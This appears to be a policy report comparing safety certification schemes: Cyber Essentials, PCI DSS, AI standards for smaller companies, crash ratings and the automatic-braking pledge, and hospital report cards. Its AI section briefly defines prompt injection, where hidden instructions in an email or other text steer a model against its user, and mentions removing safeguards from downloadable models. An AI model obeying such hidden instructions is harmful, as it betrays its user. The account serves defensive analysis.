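The British government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014 for organisations of any size. It deals with common internet attacks, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares to a thief trying a front door to see if it is unlocked. It is not meant to stop a skilled attacker targeting a particular company.

The designers consulted industry groups, which suggested many extra measures. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, they asked whether each one would make a tangible difference against attackers using publicly known tools, and bore in mind that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive for firms. They kept five controls:

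- **Firewalls** block unnecessary connections from the internet.
- **Secure configuration** means removing software and services that nobody needs, and changing default passwords.
- **User access control** gives people only the access that their work requires.
- **Malware protection** stops known malicious programs from running.
- **Security updates** fix known flaws. Firms have to install the most important ones within 14 days.

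At the basic level, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. Both certificates last a year. To make joining easier, the government offers a free preview of the questions and a free half-hour call with an adviser, according to *Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials* (2026).

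The table combines the 2025 fees for the basic level with uptake figures from CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026). The price of Plus depends on the firm's network, and even a small firm can expect to pay well over £1,000.

| Employees | Basic fee, before VAT | Certificates, year to June 2026 | Share of UK businesses of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | £320 | 16,555 | 1.4% |
| 10–49 | £440 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
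| 50–249 | £500 | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| 250 or more | £600 | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| All | | 46,245 | 3.3% |

About a third of these certificates led to Plus certification as well. CyberSmart, which sells certification, calculated the percentages from official counts. They are probably a little too high because one organisation can hold several certificates, and some holders are charities or public bodies, which the business totals leave out. The percentages also exclude the roughly four million British businesses that have no employees.

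The scheme is growing by about 20% a year, and firms renew 85–90% of certificates. But after 12 years it has reached only about one employer in 30, even though the standard has just five controls. A firm with five staff pays £320 a year, or £64 per employee, compared with 60p per employee at a firm with 1,000. Most businesses would not find £320 a large sum, so the fee alone is unlikely to explain why so few small firms take part. Many don't have anyone who understands the questions, or any customer who asks for the certificate.

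Customers' demands clearly influence whether firms get certified. Since 2014 the central government has required certification for some of its contracts, notably those involving personal information. In a survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35% of users named government contracts as their main reason for first certifying. In CyberSmart's more recent figures, outside requirements of all kinds account for only 29% of certificates, and the most common reason, at about 40%, is to give customers confidence. A firm that certifies to reassure its customers may expect them to require it soon.

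### Does certification prevent attacks?

The government's preferred evidence comes from insurance. In 2022 data, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. The figure later rose to 92%. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the responsible minister said that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improved security.

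The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that certification reduces claims. The firms had the same policy, so differences in coverage can't explain the result, but differences between the firms might. In DSIT's survey, certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never held a certificate. About three-quarters of the certified organisations had also taken precautions beyond the five controls. Firms like these would probably make fewer claims even without the scheme.

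The way certified firms get their insurance could also affect how often they claim. ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified* explains that certification includes cyber insurance for UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation. If the claims data include these firms, some may have suffered a loss but not claimed because they forgot they were insured. A firm that bought its own policy is more likely to claim.

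Selection could also hide some of the benefit. Government suppliers may attract more attackers than the average business, and the controls would then have to stop a larger share of attacks to produce the same number of claims. A percentage also doesn't show how many claims it is based on. If 1% of uncertified firms claimed each year, a 92% reduction would mean eight claims for every 10,000 certified firms, so a few extra claims would change the result noticeably.

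The official evaluation is inconclusive. The consultancy Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never certified. It did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because these are infrequent and victims often don't disclose them. It mostly asked about opinions, and 82% of users were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats.

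However, the organisations that had never certified reported similarly high understanding and confidence. The researchers put this down to overconfidence, which is plausible, since some users said certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. But if careless firms feel as safe as careful ones, the users' confidence is also poor evidence that they are secure. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. The two samples may not be comparable, because certification companies passed the survey on to their own clients, while only 6% of the uncertified organisations contacted by phone took part.

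Technical studies by the computer scientist Jose Such and colleagues provide better evidence for the controls themselves. In 2015 they examined 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and found that the five controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019 they looked at 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls dealt with 69% fully and another 29% partly.

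These results depend on firms applying the controls properly all year. In ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials*, a practitioner named Bance says that many certified organisations still install updates reactively or informally. Cyber Essentials Plus should catch more of this, because an assessor checks the machines. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a large wealth management company that asked more than 2,800 partner businesses to certify to Plus and saw security incidents fall by around 80%. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened security in other ways at the same time.

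Comparing attack rates across businesses of different sizes would be even more misleading. DSIT (2026) reported that 69% of large firms had suffered a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. Large firms are also the most likely to hold a certificate, but they have more to steal and are better at noticing intruders, so their higher rate is not evidence that certificates attract attacks.

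### The payment card standard

In 2004 the major card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, merged their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements, such as encrypting card data and logging who has used it, break down into hundreds of detailed ones. Few laws require merchants to follow the standard, although one in Nevada does. A merchant's bank writes it into the contract that lets the merchant take cards, so a shop that refuses to follow it may lose most of its customers.

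The card companies reduce the burden on small merchants by basing the checks on how many transactions a merchant handles. Under Visa's rules, a merchant that handles more than six million Visa payments a year needs a full annual assessment, which can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. Smaller merchants generally assess themselves with a questionnaire, and many also need an approved company to scan their systems every quarter. The bank decides what evidence it wants from the smallest merchants, those with fewer than 20,000 online Visa payments a year or up to a million in total.

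The questionnaire also depends on what the merchant does with card data. An online shop that leaves payments entirely to a specialist company answers a few dozen questions, while one that stores card numbers itself answers more than 200. This gives small shops a good reason not to hold the data, which probably protects customers better than a long list of rules they would struggle to follow.

A merchant that loses card data usually has to hire an investigator from an approved list. The card companies can then charge the merchant's bank for fraud and replacement cards, and the bank can pass those charges on to the merchant. After criminals stole card data from the American shoe and hat retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's banks. Genesco reimbursed them and sued Visa, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties.

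Merchants find it much easier to pass an assessment than to stay compliant. Verizon, which sells these assessments, has checked companies between their annual reviews. The share that still met every requirement fell from 55% in 2016 to 28% in 2019, before rising to 43% in 2020. The measure is strict, since a single lapse counts as a failure, but these companies knew an assessor would return.

The number of thefts the standard prevents is hard to estimate, because nearly every business that takes cards is subject to it, which leaves no good comparison group, and because chip cards and online shopping have changed fraud over the same period. Breaches don't provide a clear test either. In 2008 criminals stole data from Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor that had recently passed its assessment. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive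 said that no breached company had been found compliant at the time of the breach. But an investigator who checks hundreds of requirements after a theft will nearly always find one that the company missed, so if any lapse counts as non-compliance, almost no breach can be evidence against the standard.

PCI DSS is much more demanding than Cyber Essentials but has far more adopters, so a firm's decision to join evidently depends more on what it would lose by staying out than on how long the rules are. Length matters more after a firm joins, because a merchant that has no choice about joining can still let its precautions lapse between assessments.

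### What exists for smaller AI companies

Most companies that sell AI products adapt somebody else's model or build an application on top of it, rather than train a frontier model. Several standards now cover adapting models and building applications on them.

| Standard | Main requirements | Who checks | Cost | Known adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A management system for AI, with named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and internal audits | A certification company, with yearly visits | Often tens of thousands of dollars for a mid-sized firm | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and many smaller firms; total unclear |
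| AIUC-1 (2025) | Safeguards for AI agents against data leaks, attacks, harmful output and unreliable behaviour | An outside auditor each year, with technical tests every quarter | Depends on the product | A small number of companies that sell agents, including ElevenLabs |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) | 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to disposal | Nobody | Free, apart from staff time | Unknown |
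| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2023, since updated) | No formal requirements; a list of ten common weaknesses, with remedies | Nobody | Free, apart from staff time | Unknown, because nobody has to sign up |

None of the four appears to have any published evidence that it reduces harm, which is unsurprising given how new they are.

The OWASP list, from a non-profit community of security specialists, is the closest to a short industry guideline, and a developer can read it in an afternoon. Its first entry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model do something its user didn't want. Like the British code, the list offers no certificate, so careful developers cannot easily use it to prove to customers that they are careful.

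Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate mainly covers how they manage AI. Each company assesses its own risks and decides which of the standard's 38 suggested controls apply, but it must justify leaving out the others. Evidence on similar standards is mixed. Potoski and Prakash, the political scientists who developed the club theory, found in 2005 that American factories certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their toxic emissions faster than other factories. Certifying chemical companies under Responsible Care had no measurable effect.

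DSIT's survey included 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the much longer international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can have a certified system for managing risk and still lack some basic controls. A customer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management should probably still ask what the company has done about prompt injection.

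AIUC-1 focuses more on how the product behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, developed it for AI agents and uses the results to arrange insurance against losses that the agents cause. The link to insurance gives certification a financial value, as it does for nuclear operators. It could also make the checks more honest, because an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay the claims, whereas a credit rating agency can collect its fee for a generous grade and leave investors to bear the loss. This works only to the extent that the company that sets the standard keeps the risk instead of passing it on to other insurers.

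The claims could eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses, but the comparison would have the same selection problem as the Cyber Essentials one. Catastrophes are also too rare to show up in it.

### Can small developers afford the rules?

David Sacks's complaint that fixed costs favour large AI developers repeats a point Mark Zuckerberg made in 2018, when Congress was considering regulating Facebook. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, and that a smaller one might find this harder.

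Amodei's November 2026 outline for a law includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. If these cost $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend half.

But Sacks doesn't reject such rules for everyone. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". He objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", so the dispute is largely about which companies the rules should cover.

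The proposed threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Sacks points out that this is about 100 times less than today's leading models need (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and more start-ups will be able to as computing gets cheaper.

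However, the framework Anthropic published in June had a second condition. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's law already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A law with such a condition would exempt nearly every start-up and remove most of Sacks's objection. If the law relied on computing power alone, he would be right that it would catch more and more small companies.

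Exempting small companies through a revenue threshold could leave out the developers that the law most needs to reach. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes, in reply to Sacks, that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous because its developer earns little money. Anthropic expects the computing power needed to train a dangerous model to fall, which could put such models within reach of smaller companies.

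Both sides have a point because "small developer" covers very different firms. A firm that adapts a model to sort invoices creates hardly any risk of catastrophe, and an embedded evaluator would waste money there, but a small laboratory that releases a powerful general model for anyone to download may create a lot of risk. A threshold based on what a model can do would separate these cases better than one based on revenue or computing power, and Anthropic's framework proposes moving towards a capability threshold.

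Someone would still have to test what each model can do, but the first test needn't be expensive. A small developer could run a ready-made test, such as the virology test that the AI Safety Fund paid for, and face costlier duties only if its model scored highly. A start-up could also save money by building its product on a model that runs on a large developer's computers and relying partly on that developer's safeguards and monitoring, much as a small shop can leave card data to a payment company. No such company stands between a downloadable model and its users, and anyone who has a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

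## Car crash ratings and the automatic-braking pledge

Crash testers can buy the cars they grade and test them. They can also check whether their grades predict injuries, because many cars of the same models later crash on real roads. Researchers have done this several times, so car safety provides some of the best evidence on what a rating can do.

### Who tests the cars

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has published crash-test results since 1997. Its backers include several European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The American car-safety regulator, NHTSA, also publishes star ratings, which are separate from the safety rules that every new car must meet.

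In Euro NCAP's original frontal test, 40% of the car's width hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h. In the side test, a trolley struck the car at 50 km/h. Sensors in crash dummies recorded the forces, and Euro NCAP converted the readings into points, which it used to give the car a star rating. IIHS grades each of its tests separately as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to cars that do well in all of them.

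IIHS and Euro NCAP can test a car without the carmaker's permission. IIHS buys most of its test cars from dealers, and Euro NCAP's members can nominate any model on sale. Carmakers pay for many Euro NCAP tests of their own models, much as bond issuers pay credit rating agencies. But carmakers are much less likely to be able to buy a good grade, because the test procedure is public, crash-dummy readings leave little room for opinion, and Euro NCAP publishes the result either way.

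The first results, in February 1997, covered seven small cars. The Rover 100, whose basic design dated from 1980, got one star after its passenger compartment collapsed in the frontal test. Sales fell sharply, and Rover stopped making the car within about a year. Rover would have had to replace such an old model soon anyway, so the rating probably hastened its end rather than caused it. Volvo's S40 earned four stars that July, after carmakers had complained that the tests were too severe for any car to do so.

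### Do better-rated cars hurt fewer people?

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, compared Euro NCAP star ratings with Swedish police reports of two-car crashes between 1994 and early 2000. They compared the two drivers in the same crash because crash speed also affects injuries and would have made a simple count misleading. In crashes that severely injured or killed at least one of the two drivers, 127 drivers of three-star cars were hurt, compared with 208 drivers of the cars they collided with, a risk ratio of 0.61.

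A heavy car also protects its own driver and puts the other driver at greater risk, so Lie and Tingvall adjusted the ratios for the weight of both cars.

| Euro NCAP rating | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Risk ratio for severe or fatal injury | Same, adjusted for weight | Risk ratio for all injuries, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
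| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.04 |

They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than the others. The adjusted figures support this for four-star cars, which were 29% safer than unrated ones. But after adjustment, three-star cars were only 16% safer than two-star cars. The raw gap was twice as large because the three-star cars weighed 190 kg more on average. The ratings made no clear difference to the overall risk of injury, and most injuries were minor. Some neck injuries classed as minor cause lasting pain, and Euro NCAP added a whiplash test in 2008.

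Lie and Tingvall cautioned that the stars do not predict how an individual model will perform, and that companies that take safety seriously may simply do well both in tests and on the road. Lie also worked for the Swedish road authority, one of Euro NCAP's backers. However, later studies found the same pattern. Swedish researchers who added insurance data found a lower risk of injury in five-star cars than in two-star ones. In the United States, IIHS researchers reported that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The figure for its side test was 70%. IIHS was evaluating its own tests, but it used government records of deaths, which left little room for bias in its favor.

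Ratings can also protect people who didn't choose the car. In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared cars with medium and low scores for pedestrian protection. Pedestrians hit by medium-scoring cars had a 17% lower risk of slight permanent impairment and a 38% lower risk of more serious impairment than those hit by low-scoring cars. The difference appeared only where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, and there were too few high-scoring cars to study. Buyers have little selfish reason to pay for this protection, so in 2009 Euro NCAP made it part of the overall star rating. A carmaker could then no longer earn five stars while neglecting pedestrian protection.

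### Designing to the test

In 2012 IIHS introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This imitates a crash into a tree or pole that misses the strongest parts of the frame. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three scored good or acceptable.

Carmakers responded by redesigning their cars, but some strengthened only the side that IIHS tested. Toyota's RAV4 was rated poor in 2013, and after Toyota modified it, the 2015 model was rated good. When IIHS researchers ran the same crash on the passenger's side, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the car would have been rated poor. They tested seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did equally well on the passenger's side.

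IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars scored good. Its 2026 awards initially went to 63 models, all of which needed a good small-overlap rating. The RAV4 shows that a carmaker may fix only what the tester measures, but the driver-side test still did some good, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger.

Testers also have to replace a test that has become too easy. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) explained that its old automatic-braking test no longer distinguished good systems from mediocre ones. In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder test at higher speeds, and only three of the first ten small SUVs scored good or acceptable. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles scored good or acceptable, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*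 (2025). The two groups contained different vehicles, so some of the improvement may reflect which ones IIHS tested.

Government ratings can be harder to change. NHTSA postponed a tougher version of its star ratings by a year after the carmakers' trade association asked for a delay, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). The association fairly complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian crash-test procedures. But IIHS can change its ratings without this kind of negotiation, and the insurers that fund it save money when cars crash less.

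### The 2016 pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, IIHS (2016) announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market had promised to make it standard. IIHS and NHTSA had negotiated the terms:

- By the production year starting in September 2022, each company would fit the system to at least 95% of its cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds. It had until September 2024 to include vehicles with manual gearboxes and until September 2025 to include trucks up to 10,000 pounds.
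- The system would warn the driver and slow the vehicle by at least 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.
- Each company would report its progress every year until it reached the target, and IIHS and NHTSA would publish the figures.

The table gives nine companies' reported shares of lighter vehicles with the system. Each year ends on 31 August.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
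|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 96% | 96% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Toyota | 56% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 97% | 95%+ | 95%+ |
| Honda | 30% | 61% | 86% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Hyundai | 9% | 18% | 78% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ford | 2% | 6% | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| General Motors | 20% | 24% | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
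| Porsche | 0% | 8% | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Signatories that had reached 95% (of 20) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |

All 20 companies met the main target on time, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Few voluntary schemes have done as well, but the figures don't show how much of the progress was due to the pledge. Mercedes-Benz had nearly met the target by the first report and needed no encouragement. Ratings also encouraged carmakers to install the systems, since IIHS took them into account in its awards. Because nearly every carmaker signed the pledge, researchers have no comparison group.

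The slowest companies provide the best evidence that the pledge mattered. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche were all between 70% and 75% in 2022, and all reached at least 96% in the deadline year. Four companies are unlikely to have made such similar jumps at once if they were only following customer demand. Some of the increase could have come from parts shortages easing, since Honda blamed supply problems for its dip in 2022.

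The benefit of automatic braking itself is clearer. IIHS research found that cars with both collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without them. IIHS projected that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but that estimate depends on how soon carmakers would have added automatic braking without the pledge.

### Why outsiders could check it

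Anyone can find out whether a car model comes with automatic brakes by reading its specifications. Consumer Reports did this for IIHS's 2019 and 2020 progress reports, which printed the magazine's count beside the automakers' figures. IIHS also tested many of the systems on its track, and another laboratory could repeat those tests. By contrast, researchers scoring AI companies on their White House commitments had to grade practices they could not observe.

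Publishing results by company also let critics name the slow ones. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), a Consumer Reports executive said that General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were "letting their customers down", and warned that further delay would show the need for a law. A year later he singled out Fiat Chrysler, which was then at 14% and reached 96% within two years. The industry average was already rising fast and would have hidden the company's slow progress. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) noted that the pledge had no interim targets to identify slow companies.

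Even this simple count had gaps. Consumer Reports found automatic braking on 92% of Jaguar Land Rover's 2020 models, but none met the pledge's performance requirements. The 95% target also applied to a company's whole output, so General Motors could meet it in 2023 with the system on only 6% of its trucks between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds. The pledge never covered trucks above 10,000 pounds. In October 2026, IIHS reported that cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups still lagged behind passenger vehicles at preventing frontal crashes.

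### Did the pledge delay a law?

Two months before the carmakers signed, three consumer advocates, including a former head of NHTSA, asked the agency for a binding rule. In a follow-up letter, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) and its allies called the pledge a set of unenforceable promises negotiated to avert such a rule. A carmaker whose brakes failed to meet the terms would not have to recall any cars. The required performance was also low. A car could satisfy the pledge by slowing from 12 mph to 2 mph and still colliding, while Honda already sold cars that could stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary vehicle. The advocates predicted that the weak targets and long deadlines would keep the technology at a low level.

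NHTSA refused the request in January 2017. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), it argued that the pledge and the ratings together would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and that new rules often take six to ten years to reach all new cars. It had earlier estimated that the pledge would be three years faster than regulation.

NHTSA's refusal is strong evidence that the pledge delayed the start of rulemaking, because the agency gave the pledge as a reason not to begin. It acted only after Congress ordered it to in November 2021. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the agency's May 2024 rule requires cars, from September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

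But NHTSA was probably right that the pledge would put basic automatic braking in cars sooner. The rule's 2029 deadline comes nearly eight years after Congress ordered it. At that pace, a rule begun in January 2016 would have taken effect in late 2023, about a year after the pledge's deadline, though a simpler rule might have taken less time.

The prediction that technology would freeze was mostly wrong. By 2022 most carmakers' standard systems earned a higher IIHS grade than the pledge required, and many could detect pedestrians. IIHS then pushed carmakers further by making its test harder, which it could do without asking 20 companies to sign again.

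Carmakers kept the pledge but opposed the rule. In January 2025 their trade association sued to block it, calling it "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Consumer Reports replied in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that NHTSA had already shown the rule was feasible. In February the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

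On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with the rule. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, although the headline of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. The agency says that 2025 models struggled to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule already gave carmakers over five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of the technology. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many cars could pass the new test. The rapid improvement in IIHS's ratings suggests that carmakers can move quickly, though IIHS's hardest test is at 43 mph, well below the rule's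 62 mph.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could eventually lead to several hundred more deaths if carmakers use all the extra time. The deadline remains 2029 unless the agency adopts the delay. Until the deadline, no federal rule requires new American cars to have automatic brakes.

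## Hospital report cards and restaurant grades

Crash testers put every car through the same collision, but a hospital's death rate depends partly on how ill its patients are. A surgeon can get a better grade by operating more skilfully or by choosing healthier patients. Restaurants cannot choose their inspectors, but an inspector can overlook a fault to spare the owner a bad grade. Researchers have studied whether grading causes these distortions and whether it improves health.

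### New York's published death rates

In December 1990 New York's health department published each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. In 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November.

A raw death rate would punish surgeons who take the hardest cases, so the department adjusted for patients' illness. Hospitals reported each patient's age, other diseases, previous heart operations and similar details. From these records, statisticians estimated how much each factor raised the risk of death, and then added up the risks of a surgeon's patients to get the number of deaths to expect:

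adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × the state's average death rate

Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people, the model predicts eight deaths, and six occur. The raw death rate is 3%. If the state average is also 3%, the surgeon looks ordinary on the raw rate. The adjusted rate is 6 ÷ 8 × 3%, or 2.25%, which is lower because the surgeon's patients were sicker than average.

Hannan and colleagues, who had helped to develop the system, reported in 1994 that New York's adjusted death rate had fallen by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The raw rate fell much less, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The two falls differ because hospital records showed sicker patients in 1992 than in 1989. Patients may have been sicker, but hospitals may also have started to record illnesses more thoroughly, which raises the number of expected deaths and so lowers the adjusted rate even if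 care has not improved. Peterson and colleagues later avoided some of this uncertainty by comparing elderly bypass patients in New York with those elsewhere. They attributed a fall of 0.7 percentage points in deaths within 30 days to the report cards.

### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

Both studies counted only people who had the operation. If surgeons turned away the patients most likely to die, the death rate after surgery would fall even if nobody operated any better.

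*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives several reasons why surgeons might do this despite the adjustment. A surgeon can see differences between patients that the model leaves out. For example, of two patients with diabetes on their records, one may be visibly frailer. A weak surgeon also has a reason to prefer healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with them and the weakness is harder to detect. Luck also matters more in small samples. A surgeon with 100 patients who each have a 3% risk of dying has about an 8% chance of losing six or more, twice the expected number. One such year could ruin a career, and a lucky year brings no comparable reward. In a survey cited in the paper, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

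To test for avoidance, the researchers needed a group of patients that surgeons could not select. They chose elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, because ambulances bring in these patients whatever their prospects. Some of them later have bypass surgery, which is usually planned in advance, so the surgeon has time to refuse. The data covered about 1.8 million heart attack patients across the United States between 1987 and 1994. The researchers used the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year to measure how ill they had been before the heart attack.

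| Change in average hospital spending in the year before treatment, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with report cards. Using difference-in-differences, which compares changes in the two states with changes elsewhere, the researchers estimated that report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Healthier patients accounted for all of the increase. Sicker patients, meaning those hospitalized during the previous year, had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open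 a blocked artery.

The sicker patients fared worse as a result. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks became more common. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but in another the increase was not statistically significant. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose by about 4% on average.

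Dranove and colleagues also analyzed only people who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had done, and found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The policy therefore looked like a success in this group, although it looked like a failure when they used the same data to study everyone who might have needed the operation.

The report cards had one clear benefit. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Supporters of public grades had hoped for this, but the researchers estimated that it did not make up for the harm.

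Only two states had introduced report cards of this kind, so some other change in their heart care could be mistaken for an effect of publication. The harm to sicker patients persisted when the researchers allowed for existing trends and when they compared the two states only with three of their neighbours, though the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant in that second comparison. The data also end within four years of the first report card, and the long-run effect could be better, because poor surgeons might eventually stop performing bypasses and others might improve.

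Dranove and colleagues' suggested remedy is to grade hospitals on all patients who arrive with an illness, instead of only those who have a particular operation. A hospital could not then easily remove a heart attack patient from its count by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in this period, and the researchers found no robust evidence there of a shift in who had surgery. Heart attack patients in those two states also had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure, though the researchers treated this only as a side check.

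### Public reports, private reports and no reports

A hospital might improve after a bad grade because it fears losing patients, is embarrassed, or did not know about the problem. A study in Wisconsin helps to separate these reasons. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals in and around Madison. It rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected on deaths and complications, with separate ratings for surgery, heart care and maternity care. It listed the best hospitals at the top in a coloured band. Newspapers carried the report, and employers posted it to their staff.

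In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler calculated the same ratings for the state's other general hospitals. They randomly chose some of these hospitals to receive their own results in private and sent the rest nothing. About nine months later they asked all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they analysed new performance data obtained two years after the report.

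| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement efforts in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | About two-thirds of 15 | Nearly two-thirds of 12 |

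Bleeding after birth was a major cause of the poor maternity scores. Hospitals with private reports had the same information about their own performance as those with public reports but were far less likely to act on it, so lack of information cannot have been the main obstacle. The publicly rated hospitals were more likely to act even though their staff were the most critical of the report's accuracy, especially where maternity scores were low.

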